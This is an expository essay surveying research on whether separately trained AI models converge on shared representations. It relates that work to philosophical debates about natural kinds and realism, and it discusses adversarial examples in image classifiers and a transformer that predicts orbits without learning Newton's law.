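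Tests of the prediction that better language models will keep moving closer to vision models have also had mixed results. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the 2024 study. Agreement with vision models levelled off as scores on reasoning and general knowledge benchmarks rose, and the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued when agreement was compared with scores on benchmarks closer to predicting text.

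### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure, based on which items are near each other, with global measures that depend on distances or similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes both the scale of the measure and whether it depends on distances. A fair test also needs a global measure that disregards distance, so they use one based on the minimum spanning tree. This tree connects all the items, directly or through other items, with the shortest possible total length of connections. The score is the share of connections that two models' trees have in common.

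On the same 204 pairs of models, this score rose with model size much as the neighbour score did, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on whether the models also agree about its length. If the lengths are *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ, after putting both models on a common scale, the weight is

exp(−|log *d*ᴬ − log *d*ᴮ| / τ),

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one model keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and practically nothing at τ = 0.01. The total scores fell in a similar way, to about 84%, 37% and 6% of their original values, and by nearly the same amount for neighbours as for trees. A lower score under a stricter test is no surprise. More tellingly, the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened as the test became stricter.

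You et al. conclude that models share structure at local and global scales, but much less geometry. The evidence that they share less geometry is convincing, but the evidence for shared global structure is weaker. A minimum spanning tree always connects each item to its nearest neighbour, so a tree score partly repeats the neighbour score at *k* = 1. Shi et al. found that these nearest-neighbour connections make up about 88% of the tree connections that vision and language models share. The remaining connections, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but they couldn't establish that these matches increase with model size.

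*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation of why models agree more on which items are neighbours than on the distances between them. The paper assumes that each item has a few attributes out of a very long list, and that a model's vector for the item is roughly the sum of one direction for each attribute, plus noise. An item's attributes are the same for every model, but their directions and strengths depend on the model. A dog and a cat might share "animal", "furry" and "pet", while a dog and a lorry share none of these. Any model with little noise will then put the dog nearer to the cat than to the lorry, but how much nearer depends on how strongly the model represents each attribute.

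Three findings fit this account:

- When Bangachev and colleagues rewrote the vectors with sparse autoencoders, models for images and text often agreed more on the results than on the original vectors.
- Subtracting a model's average vector and scaling the rest to equal length, which removes some of its peculiarities, consistently increased agreement.
- Models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The pattern matched noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, as the error of an average shrinks with more samples.

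The first finding is consistent with the earlier result that two sparse autoencoders often learn different entries from the same network. Two dictionaries can have different entries and still give the same neighbours, much as two libraries can use different subject headings and still shelve the same books together. The account therefore doesn't need a unique list of attributes.

### Agreement in effects and differences inside

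All these scores compare where models put items, but they don't measure how the models use those positions to produce an output. Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied this next step in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared these directions across 23 language models, using a version of CKA whose chance level is zero. In late layers, models from different families scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Within families, agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

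They also used a direction from one model to change another model's answers. They fitted a rotation from Llama 3.1, which was trained only on text, to Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. The 1,446 words used to fit it didn't include the test objects. They then took Llama's direction for "elephant" minus its direction for "dog", rotated it into Qwen's space and added it to the left half of an image showing two dogs. Qwen's answer described an elephant on the left and still a dog on the right. Across many such tests with four language models, Qwen named the new object in the altered half 92% of the time, and never did so when the rotation was fitted to shuffled words.

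This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it comes from an intervention. But Qwen had learned from images paired with text, which could have aligned its directions with those of language models. Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with image classifiers that had never received any text. The rotated directions still worked, but had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. Two-thirds of the increase went to related categories, so this agreement was also largely coarse. These classifiers had still learned from labels that people chose. Vision models trained without labels or text showed no such alignment, although their representations resembled those of language models.

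Two networks can also give the same outputs but work very differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures.

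The outputs were almost identical. But in the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye without changing the rest of the face. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because it handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should vary separately affect one another.

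Koepke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can behave alike without sharing internal structure, and it does show that equal outputs don't guarantee equal representations. It is weaker evidence about large models, because a network that only has to draw one picture has little need to represent a mouth as a separate part. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only from models trained on many tasks, and nobody has yet shown how fractured large models are in this way.

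The choice of test items limits all of these results. Yao and colleagues point out that two models may give the same neighbours for one set of inputs and different ones for another. Much of the evidence comes from the same 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. Bangachev and colleagues' results for rare words suggest that agreement is lower for material that is rare in training data. The most reliable finding is that trained models agree with one another on coarse groupings of the inputs they were tested on.

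## What agreement between learners would show

If models that learned separately sort their inputs into similar groups, it is tempting to conclude that they have found real divisions. The argument goes like this:

1. Learners that differ in design, data and objective sort things in similar ways.
2. The best explanation is that the world has this structure.
3. So the categories they share are probably real.

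Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, observes that if networks discover real patterns, networks with different designs should converge. That is plausible, but the argument needs the reverse, that convergence shows the patterns are real. Convergence could have other causes, and the argument has to rule them out, just as a doctor who sees a rash has to rule out allergies before diagnosing measles.

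"Real" can also mean several things here. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, distinguish three claims: that models share a structure, that this structure is accurate, and that it captures reality at its most fundamental level. They accept the first, take no position on the second and reject the third. Agreement scores are direct evidence only about whether models share a structure.

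### Convergent realism

Philosophers have long made a similar argument about scientists. Convergent realists such as Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd held that theories in the mature sciences get closer to the truth over time, because their growing success would otherwise be hard to explain. Huh and colleagues linked their Platonic Representation Hypothesis to this view, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

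The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1981 that many successful theories were false. Nineteenth-century physicists made excellent predictions about light by treating it as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. Others explained much about heat by treating it as a fluid, caloric. Neither the ether nor caloric exists. Almost all physicists once believed in the ether, so their agreement didn't protect them from error either.

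The history of scurvy, as told in *Scurvy and the Ontology of Natural Kinds* (Magnus 2023), shows how a category, in this case citrus, can succeed for a while without being the right one. In 1747 James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors and found that oranges and lemons worked best, though he believed that moist air was the main cause of the disease. The British navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795, then switched in 1860 to West Indian limes, which contained much less vitamin C. Nobody noticed the difference, because ships had become fast enough to carry fresh food. Polar expeditions in the early twentieth century then suffered badly from scurvy, at a time when most doctors blamed a poison in spoiled food.

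John Worrall replied to Laudan that theories often get relations right even when they are wrong about the things related. Augustin Fresnel assumed an ether when he worked out how much light a glass surface reflects, and physicists kept his equations after they gave up the ether. This reply suits trained models because agreement scores also compare relations. But Worrall defends the equations and not the category "ether", so his reply gives little support to a claim about categories.

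### Agreement from a common source

How much agreement proves depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Suppose two networks each put all jade in one group, and call this result *A*. The odds that jade is one mineral and not two are then

P(one | *A*) / P(two | *A*) = [P(*A* | one) / P(*A* | two)] × [P(one) / P(two)].

If both networks learned from jewellers' labels, they would put jade in one group whether it was one mineral or two. The first ratio on the right would then be about 1, so their agreement would barely change the odds that jade is one mineral. Suppose instead that two laboratories measured crystals separately and trained their networks without labels. If the networks would produce one group 90% of the time when jade is one mineral, but only 5% of the time when it is two, the same agreement multiplies those odds by 18.

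Most current models are more like the first pair, because they learn from photographs and text that people made, often from the same websites. Cameras record the narrow band of light that people can see, microphones record the range that people can hear, and people decide what is worth recording. Photographs of cars and sentences about them both come from people who drive and buy cars. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the sample, but people also designed the instruments that produce these data, to detect what they thought mattered. The models may therefore be converging on the world as people record it.

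This is a good reason not to treat the models as independent evidence, but a weaker reason to doubt the categories themselves, because a filter mostly affects which regularities reach a model. Cats have whiskers whichever photographs people choose. Selection can create regularities, though. If people mainly photograph wolves in winter, wolves and snow appear together more often in the photographs than in the forest. An agreement score can't show whether a regularity comes from nature or from the selection.

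Animals provide a partial check. Ramidi and Scharp describe how Cichy and colleagues compared brain responses to the same 92 pictures of objects in people and macaques. Pairs of pictures that produced similar activity in people tended to do so in macaques too. Macaques can't have learned this from human text or labels, but they share our kind of eyes and most of our evolutionary history.

Human-made data can also produce agreement about things that don't exist. In Ramidi and Scharp's example, the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar positions in their respective models, near the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons have a similar position among other pictures. A realist can correctly answer that the models have found a real pattern in stories and art, but that makes "dragon" a category of human culture, which can't be used to learn about animals.

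Learners may also agree because they are built alike. Nearly all large language models share one basic design, and even networks with random weights can agree about real texts. Huh and colleagues mention that networks share a tendency toward simple solutions, but this tendency leads to the truth only if the world is simple in the same sense as those solutions.

### Sharks, dolphins and the pressure to compress

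*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published online in May 2026, compares learning with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both have to move through water quickly without wasting energy. In the same way, learners with similar data and pressures should arrive at similar abstractions.

The most general pressure on learners is to compress. Describing every atom in an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a few, such as its position and speed, are enough for most purposes. Any learner with limited memory and computing power therefore benefits from treating the apple as one object.

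According to the post, learners do converge, but this alone doesn't show that their abstractions are features of the world, as they are under the natural abstraction hypothesis. Convergence may depend on things the learners happen to have in common. For example, a shark's shape depends on having a spine, and squid and octopuses, which have none, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. On this view, how much aliens' concepts agree with ours should depend on what they share with us. Any aliens in our universe should discover arithmetic and geometry. Those that live at our scale should also have categories like "liquid", "container" and "tool", and only those that study Earth or learn from human data should have "chair" and "money".

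One commenter on the post argues that convergent wings and the physical laws of flight are parts of one phenomenon, since wings would not have converged without the laws. This seems right, and it means that explaining agreement by compression only partly competes with explaining it by structure in the world, since a learner can only compress data that contain a pattern. But the same data may contain several useful patterns, as in Dennett's example of the two gamblers, and what the learners have in common may determine which one they all use.

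Another commenter argues that the important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal, and that the hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting if learners need to share more than these. How much more they need to share may vary with the environment. A third commenter expects learners to agree closely about a small world like chess, but to depend more on their own histories in a strategy game whose world can be put together in many ways.

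Image classifiers show how much a learner's categories can depend on its design. They usually agree with people about photographs of apples, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label the image a toaster. The post describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers for copies of an image at several resolutions. The changes needed to fool these classifiers made sense to people. For example, a cloud was classified as a mountain after the image was altered to give it a dark outline and turn its white areas into snow. So ordinary photographs were not enough to produce a humanlike category of mountains, and requiring consistency across resolutions brought the classifiers much closer to one.

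### What the shared states are about

Suppose every wolf in a set of test photographs stands in snow and no other animal does. A network that detects wolves and a network that detects snow could then produce the same table of similarities and get a perfect agreement score.

Landau and Keren connect this kind of difficulty with Fodor's disjunction problem, a puzzle about thoughts. Seeing a dog normally produces a certain state in someone's brain, but a horse in poor light sometimes produces it too. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the person is mistaken about the horse. But if a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person is not mistaken. Causes also don't settle whether the state is about the dog, the light reflected from it or the image on the retina. Landau and Keren argue that similarity tables have the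 same limitation, because they record which inputs produce similar states but not which of those states are errors.

A common answer is that what a state represents depends on its function. Natural selection gives states in animals their functions, but it can't have done this for a language model's states. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's view that learning from success and failure can also give a state a function. They recommend finding out which parts of a network use a state, and for what task. Murphy and Brostow's experiment partly does this by showing that a direction from one model changed another model's answer from dogs to an elephant. But it doesn't show whether the direction stands for elephants or for the way elephants look in pictures.

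Landau and Keren also suggest that Gröger and colleagues' discovery of inflated scores is a practical example of the disjunction problem. This seems mistaken. Calibration can remove agreement that arises by chance, but it can't separate wolves from snow, because the two do appear together in those photographs. More varied photographs could separate them. Knowing that models draw the boundary in the right place across many conditions may be enough to show that they have found a real division, even if we can't say exactly what their states are about.

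*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper, interprets the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in relational terms. Huh and colleagues' mathematics concerns only relations among inputs and how often things occur together, and it doesn't require an ideal reality behind the data. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, the paper describes categories as useful compressions whose members resemble one another as relatives do, with no single feature common to all. On this reading, images and words match because people use them together, within physical limits, and the shared geometry reflects people's practices at one point in time, which keep changing.

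The point about the mathematics is correct, but those physical limits are compatible with realism. People can change what counts as a marriage, but not the temperature at which gold melts. If practice explains most of the agreement, models trained on texts from different centuries should disagree about many categories. If they disagree about marriage but agree about metals, practice explains only part of the agreement.

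### When convergence makes a kind natural

All these difficulties concern the step from agreement to naturalness. This step is much shorter on Franklin-Hall's theory, because a kind is natural if a wide range of inquirers would have a use for it. She calls such kinds categorical bottlenecks because different purposes lead to the same category. The theory also avoids the coordination challenge, because it does not make natural kinds fully independent of us.

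Franklin-Hall specifies which inquirers count by imagining a space in which those with similar aims and abilities are close together. Someone who shares all our scientific interests except the behaviour of wombats is near us, while someone who only wants to know which animals are faster than others is far away. Inquirers count if they are within some distance of us. A natural kind needn't be the best possible category for each of them.

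Whether there are any bottlenecks depends on the world. Inquirers who care about different properties of tigers than we do will still want the category "tiger" if those properties belong to the same cluster. The category "streamlined swimmer", which includes sharks and dolphins, is useful for studying movement through water but little else. Franklin-Hall allows that someone impressed by such uses could mistake groups based on body shape for natural kinds, but could correct the mistake by finding that groups based on evolution serve many more purposes.

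Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the learners differ in their senses, tasks and data. A hundred language models that learned to predict the same web text are so alike that their agreement shows little more than one model would. Even with varied learners, we would have to ask which categories would serve each learner well, not just which ones it uses, because a model may lack a category that would have helped it.

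Philosophers disagree about whether this is realism. Franklin-Hall says it isn't, because we decide how far the range extends. Magnus, who has a similar theory, calls himself a realist. He thinks natural kinds are the categories that scientists must use to succeed in a given field. He argues that vitamin C is a natural kind for nutrition, even though it is a vitamin only for the few animals, such as people and guinea pigs, that can't make their own. Scurvy would occur whether or not anyone wanted to study it. Both philosophers think that many categories fail because of how the world is.

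### What different societies agree on

Mayr found that people in New Guinea agreed with western scientists about species, but other comparisons have also found disagreements. Ludwig reviews such comparisons in *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*. Jared Diamond found that 85% of 110 bird categories used by the Fore of Papua New Guinea corresponded exactly to scientific ones. Among the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico, the figure was 61% for plants and, depending on the method, 44% to 92% for animals.

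Ludwig argues that shared conventions can't explain so much agreement. He imagines people who classify animals only by how likely they are to attack and how to behave when meeting them. Zoologists use anatomy, genes and ancestry instead. The two groups have no criteria in common, but both would pick out jaguars. Slater's stable clusters explain why, since the properties of jaguars occur together so reliably that any few of them identify the same animals.

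The disagreements have several causes:

- **No cluster.** The Tzeltal category *bol lu'* contains mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown, and its members have little in common except that nobody eats them.
- **A local cluster.** *Tsa' wakax* are small brown mushrooms with thin stalks that grow on grassland between June and October. These properties probably go together in the Tzeltal highlands but not everywhere.
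- **Missing knowledge.** The Irula of southern India recognised a grass, *sunai pul*, that botanists had overlooked. DNA tests confirmed that it was a separate species.
- **Different priorities.** The Itza' Maya of Guatemala put bats with birds. Bats and birds share wings, light bones, many of the same enemies and an important role in spreading seeds, but zoologists care more about descent.

The last case is difficult for Franklin-Hall. Many societies around the world group bats with birds, so the category serves quite a wide range of inquirers. Ludwig argues that we can't say how far these people are from zoologists without deciding which aims and abilities matter most. Knowing about genes doesn't make seeds less important, so zoologists aren't right about bats simply because they know more.

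The comparison is better evidence for real clusters than for a single correct classification. Rosenberg's reply to Mayr, that all humans may share a way of seeing, also applies here. Trained models could widen the range of learners compared, but only if they learn from something other than human descriptions.

### Tests, and models of molecules

Three changes to an experiment could help to separate the explanations. The table gives what each explanation, taken alone, predicts about agreement.

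| Change | Shared data | Shared learning biases | Structure in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect each learner's data separately | Falls | Persists | Persists |
| Use very different designs | Persists | Falls | Persists |
| Show each learner different properties of the same things, without common labels | Falls | Falls | Persists |

The third test is a version of Ludwig's jaguar example. Comparing images with captions is only a weak form of it, because someone usually looked at the image to write the caption. Comparing molecules' chemistry with descriptions of their smell is a better one. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Kumar and colleagues in which chemically similar molecules tended to receive similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program given only the chemistry predicted the descriptions with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

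Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the largest test on scientific data so far in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. They compared 59 models, most of which had learned about molecules, materials or proteins. Some predicted energies and forces from the positions of atoms. Others were given molecules as strings of letters that encode which atoms are bonded to which.

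For small molecules, the string models and the position models agreed more than Huh and colleagues' vision and language models did, though scores from different test sets are only roughly comparable. These molecules were close to their most stable shapes, so their bonds nearly determine where the atoms are. Protein models that read sequences and models that use three-dimensional structures agreed almost twice as strongly as the best pairs of string and position models did for small molecules. The protein comparison is close to the third test, but the structure models had also learned to link structures to sequences.

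Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately also had representations more like those of the best model, UMA Medium. Shared training data may explain part of this trend. UMA was trained on OMat24, the collection that supplied the test materials, so other models trained on OMat24 could resemble it because of that data as well as their accuracy. But the trend also appeared among models in the same family that differed mainly in size, which shared data can't easily explain.

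Training data and model design both had large effects on how alike the models were. On familiar kinds of materials, models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different data. Edamadaka and colleagues then tested the models on large molecules unlike anything most of them had been trained on. Nearly all performed badly, yet they represented almost the same information, and models with similar designs now grouped together. They agreed more on measures of overall structure than they had for familiar materials, but less about which molecules were close neighbours. The models were alike largely because they missed the same things, so agreement without accuracy is a poor sign that learners have found real divisions in nature.

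One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that its solution is too specialised. Orb V3, which many of the other models resembled, did much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied set of molecules. This fits the idea that succeeding more generally makes models converge, but it is only one case.

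Even these models learn energies from simulations that approximate quantum mechanics, not directly from nature. Most of the materials models learned from closely related versions of one approximation, so they could converge on its errors. MACE-OFF learned from a different approximation, which may partly explain why it differs from the others. A better test would be to train some models on simulations and others on laboratory measurements, then check whether they agree about materials that neither group has seen and whether their predictions are correct.

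## Features that predict well without marking a real division

A model that predicts accurately may still have learned something other than the division people think it found. Image classifiers are the best-known case, because a change too small for people to see can alter the label they give a photograph. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In the most famous one, they added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a network that had labelled it correctly then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other changes are visible but mean nothing to people. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, mentions patterned glasses that made face recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

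An image designed to fool one network often fools others trained on different pictures, and they often give it the same wrong label. Many researchers first thought that the networks had memorised chance patterns in their training pictures, but that would not explain why the errors are shared.

### How an invisible pattern can be informative

Suppose that 1,000 particular pixels are each, on average, 4 steps brighter in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs, on a scale from 0 to 255. Each pixel varies from one photograph to the next, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 40 steps. Someone who guessed the animal from one of these pixels would be right 52% of the time. The average of all 1,000 varies much less, so a guess based on it would be right 94% of the time. But if an attacker darkened each of these pixels by 4 steps in a photograph of a cat, their average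 would look like the average for a dog, and nobody would be able to see the change.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that real networks rely on features like this one. They write the two possible labels as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and treat a feature as a function *f* that gives each input *x* a number. A feature is useful if

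average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0,

and robust if it stays useful after the worst small change δ that an attacker may make:

average of min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) > 0.

If *f* measures how far the average brightness is above or below the midpoint between cats and dogs, the first quantity is 2 steps and the second is −2 steps. The feature is useful but fragile, and ordinary training rewards features only for being useful.

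### Learning from the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats, deer and trucks.

1. They trained a network in the usual way.
2. They gave each training photograph a new label and altered the photograph until the network agreed with that label. On average the alteration was less than 1% of the brightness range.
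3. They trained a second network from scratch on the altered photographs with the new labels. To a person, most of these photographs simply looked mislabelled.
4. They tested the second network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

They also ran the test on a simplified version of ImageNet with nine categories.

| Training set | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
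| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each label replaced by the next on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. In the last row, every cat in the training set had the label "deer", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary cats deer. The second network made this kind of mistake on only 16.2% of the test photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues used a network that resists attacks to make the alterations, a new network trained on the altered photographs labeled only 5.8% of the test photographs correctly and made the shape-based mistake on 65.5%.

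Their other experiment removed the fragile features. They altered an unrelated picture until an attack-resistant network represented it almost identically to a given training photograph. They did this for every photograph in the training set and trained a new network on the resulting pictures. This network withstood 22% of attacks that always succeeded against an ordinary network, but it was less accurate on unaltered photographs (85.4% versus 95.25%).

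This ten-point loss exaggerates how much the fragile features contribute, because rebuilding the pictures also lowered accuracy. When Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training set with an ordinary network, which kept the fragile features, accuracy was 87.7%. By that comparison, the fragile features added only about two points. Training a network on the original photographs to resist attacks lowered accuracy by about four points.

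### Bugs as well as features

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples have no such explanation. Nakkiran altered photographs so that one network gave the wrong label while ten others still gave the right one. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Alterations made in the usual way fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on Nakkiran's altered photographs with the wrong labels also learned nothing useful for classifying ordinary photographs. It classified 2.5% of them correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on the usual alterations.

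Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each picture was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth of them had the wrong label. With black at −1 and white at +1, a good classifier could tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A network learned a robust rule after one pass through the data. But after it memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 could reverse its classification of almost any test picture.

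Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their claim was that useful fragile features exist, so fixing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They had never meant to rule out bugs. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support, because the alterations that fooled only one network were the ones a new network learned nothing from. Their reply seems right, and researchers still distinguish bugs from useful fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reserves the term "adversarial bugs" for blind spots in one set of weights.

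Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, someone can invent a fragile one that matches it on all natural photographs and differs only on altered ones, so every dataset has fragile features under the definition. The invented feature resembles "grue", which matches "green" in every case examined so far. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition includes such features, but argue that their experiment did not depend on them. If the alterations had changed only the useless part of such a feature, the second network would have learned the useful part with the wrong label and done badly on ordinary photographs.

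### Real pattern, noise or artefact

A feature that helps to classify new photographs of animals is more than noise, but it may not be a property of the animals. Buckner points out that it may instead be an artefact, a systematic pattern produced by the interaction of an instrument with the world. For example, a lens flare appears whenever a camera with a certain lens faces a bright light. The flare helps us work out where the light is, but the row of coloured discs in the photograph is not present in the scene.

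The Doppler effect is similar. If a train approaches at 30 metres per second with its horn sounding at 400 hertz, someone beside the track hears about 439 hertz, and about 368 once the train has passed. The horn itself hasn't changed, but a listener who understands the effect can use the shift to calculate the train's speed. Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast rain is moving.

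Buckner's example from signal processing is the Gibbs overshoot. Engineers often describe a signal as a sum of smooth waves. If the signal jumps suddenly from −1 to 1, the sum rises too high just after the jump. It peaks at 1.18 with either five waves or 125, but the peak comes a twentieth of a cycle after the jump with five waves and a five-hundredth of a cycle after it with 125. Adding waves therefore moves the error closer to the jump without making it much smaller.

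The overshoot is useful because it shows where the signal jumps, but misleading because the signal itself never rises above 1. A doctor measuring a patient's heart rate might welcome it because it makes the beats easier to tell apart, but an engineer who set a pacemaker's voltage by the height of the peak could make a serious mistake. Artefacts can be both useful and misleading because they depend on the instrument as well as the world. They carry information about the world, but we would be wrong to treat them as properties of the thing we are measuring.

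Buckner concludes that whether something counts as an artefact may depend on our purposes, because people often define artefacts as unwanted effects of processing. It seems better to separate what causes an effect from whether we should use it. The method determines the height of the overshoot whether or not anyone wants it, and our purposes only bear on whether to use it.

### When people cannot see a real pattern

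Dismissing a feature because people can't see it would be just as hasty. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three. Plumage that looks dull to us may therefore be striking to a bird choosing a mate, and we would need to know this to explain the choice. The difference is in the feathers, and an instrument that measures the light they reflect can detect it.

Buckner suggests the same could be true in sciences where the patterns are too complex for people to grasp. For instance, networks that predict how proteins fold may rely on combinations of properties spread along the whole molecule. On Quine's account, our inborn sense of similarity would not have prepared us to notice such combinations.

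The boundary between visible and invisible features is also less sharp than it looks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In an experiment that Buckner describes, people shown adversarial images did much better than chance at guessing which label a computer would choose.

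### What would settle the matter

Testing a network on new photographs can help distinguish patterns from noise. The fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues pass this test, even on a more recently collected set of photographs. The networks trained on seemingly mislabelled images classified 44% and 55% of that set correctly.

Another test is whether networks of different designs learn the same features. Buckner compares this to sociologists studying a question with several methods, none of which they fully trust, and believing an answer that the methods agree on. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on their altered photographs, and all five learned something from them. The designs that learned most were also the easiest to fool with images made for the original network. So these features are not peculiar to one network, but agreement between networks can't rule out an artefact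 introduced when the data were prepared. For example, every picture in CIFAR-10 is a photograph shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. If the shrinking leaves different traces in fur and in metal, every network could learn them.

To rule out that a feature is an artefact of how the pictures were made, researchers would have to photograph the same animals with different cameras and prepare the pictures differently. A feature that vanished would be an artefact. They could also alter the animals. If a feature responds to the texture of fur, clipping a cat's fur should change its response.

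Buckner recommends intervention too, and gives a personal example. While living in Germany, Buckner had a migraine aura, a jagged visual disturbance, only when cycling through one forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but stopping it with medicine wouldn't have changed the forest. Buckner admits that requiring successful intervention in every case would be too strict. Astronomers can't intervene on distant stars, but they can observe them with different telescopes.

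The features that Ilyas and colleagues found are not noise by these tests, but their experiments don't show whether the features are patterns in the animals or artefacts of the photographs.

### A classifier with jittery eyes

Classifiers and people respond to different features, possibly because of how the classifiers are designed. People never see an object as one fixed grid of pixels, because their eyes keep making tiny movements and the image is blurred away from the centre of vision. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, imitated this by giving a network four copies of each picture at once, between 4 and 32 pixels wide, each with random noise and small shifts. They also combined predictions from several layers, because an attack that changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car often doesn't change the predictions from earlier layers.

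The network still classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it classified about 48% correctly. Alterations that changed the network's classification usually looked to people like the new category. The post on convergent abstractions took its example of a cloud turning into a mountain from this work, and used it to argue that humanlike categories depend on a learner's design.

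Later tests weakened that argument. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier from its published code and found that the original attacks had been too weak. Stronger attacks of the same size reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These are corrected figures, because Fort found a programming error in the first version that had made the alterations too large. Some of the successful alterations resembled the category the classifier switched to, but others looked like nothing in particular.

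Zhang and colleagues show that a model can fail to be robust even when the changes that fool it usually make sense to people, contrary to what Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed. The new design brought the network closer to people in one respect, since it had learned something about how mountains look. But invisible changes could still push most pictures across the network's category boundaries, so it did not draw those boundaries where people do.

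### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Orbits make a cleaner test than photographs because we know the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a star. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

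Vafa and colleagues then asked whether this network would use Newton's law when it learned a related task. The law gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. They continued the network's training on our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions, and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same few examples.

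In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, a program searched for a short formula to fit the network's predictions. For five random samples it found five different formulas, such as *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When it fitted the simple method's predictions instead, it found Newton's law all five times. The strange formulas confirm that the network's predictions had little to do with Newton's law. They are probably not laws that the network follows, though, since a search that has to fit bad predictions may well return a different answer each time.

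Missing information about the planets' masses doesn't explain the result for our solar system, because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass made no difference. Without that step, the test might have been unfair, since a light planet's path around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so positions alone can't reveal the strength of the force on it. In the larger test, they also supplied two true forces for each new system. They later trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses, and it did no better.

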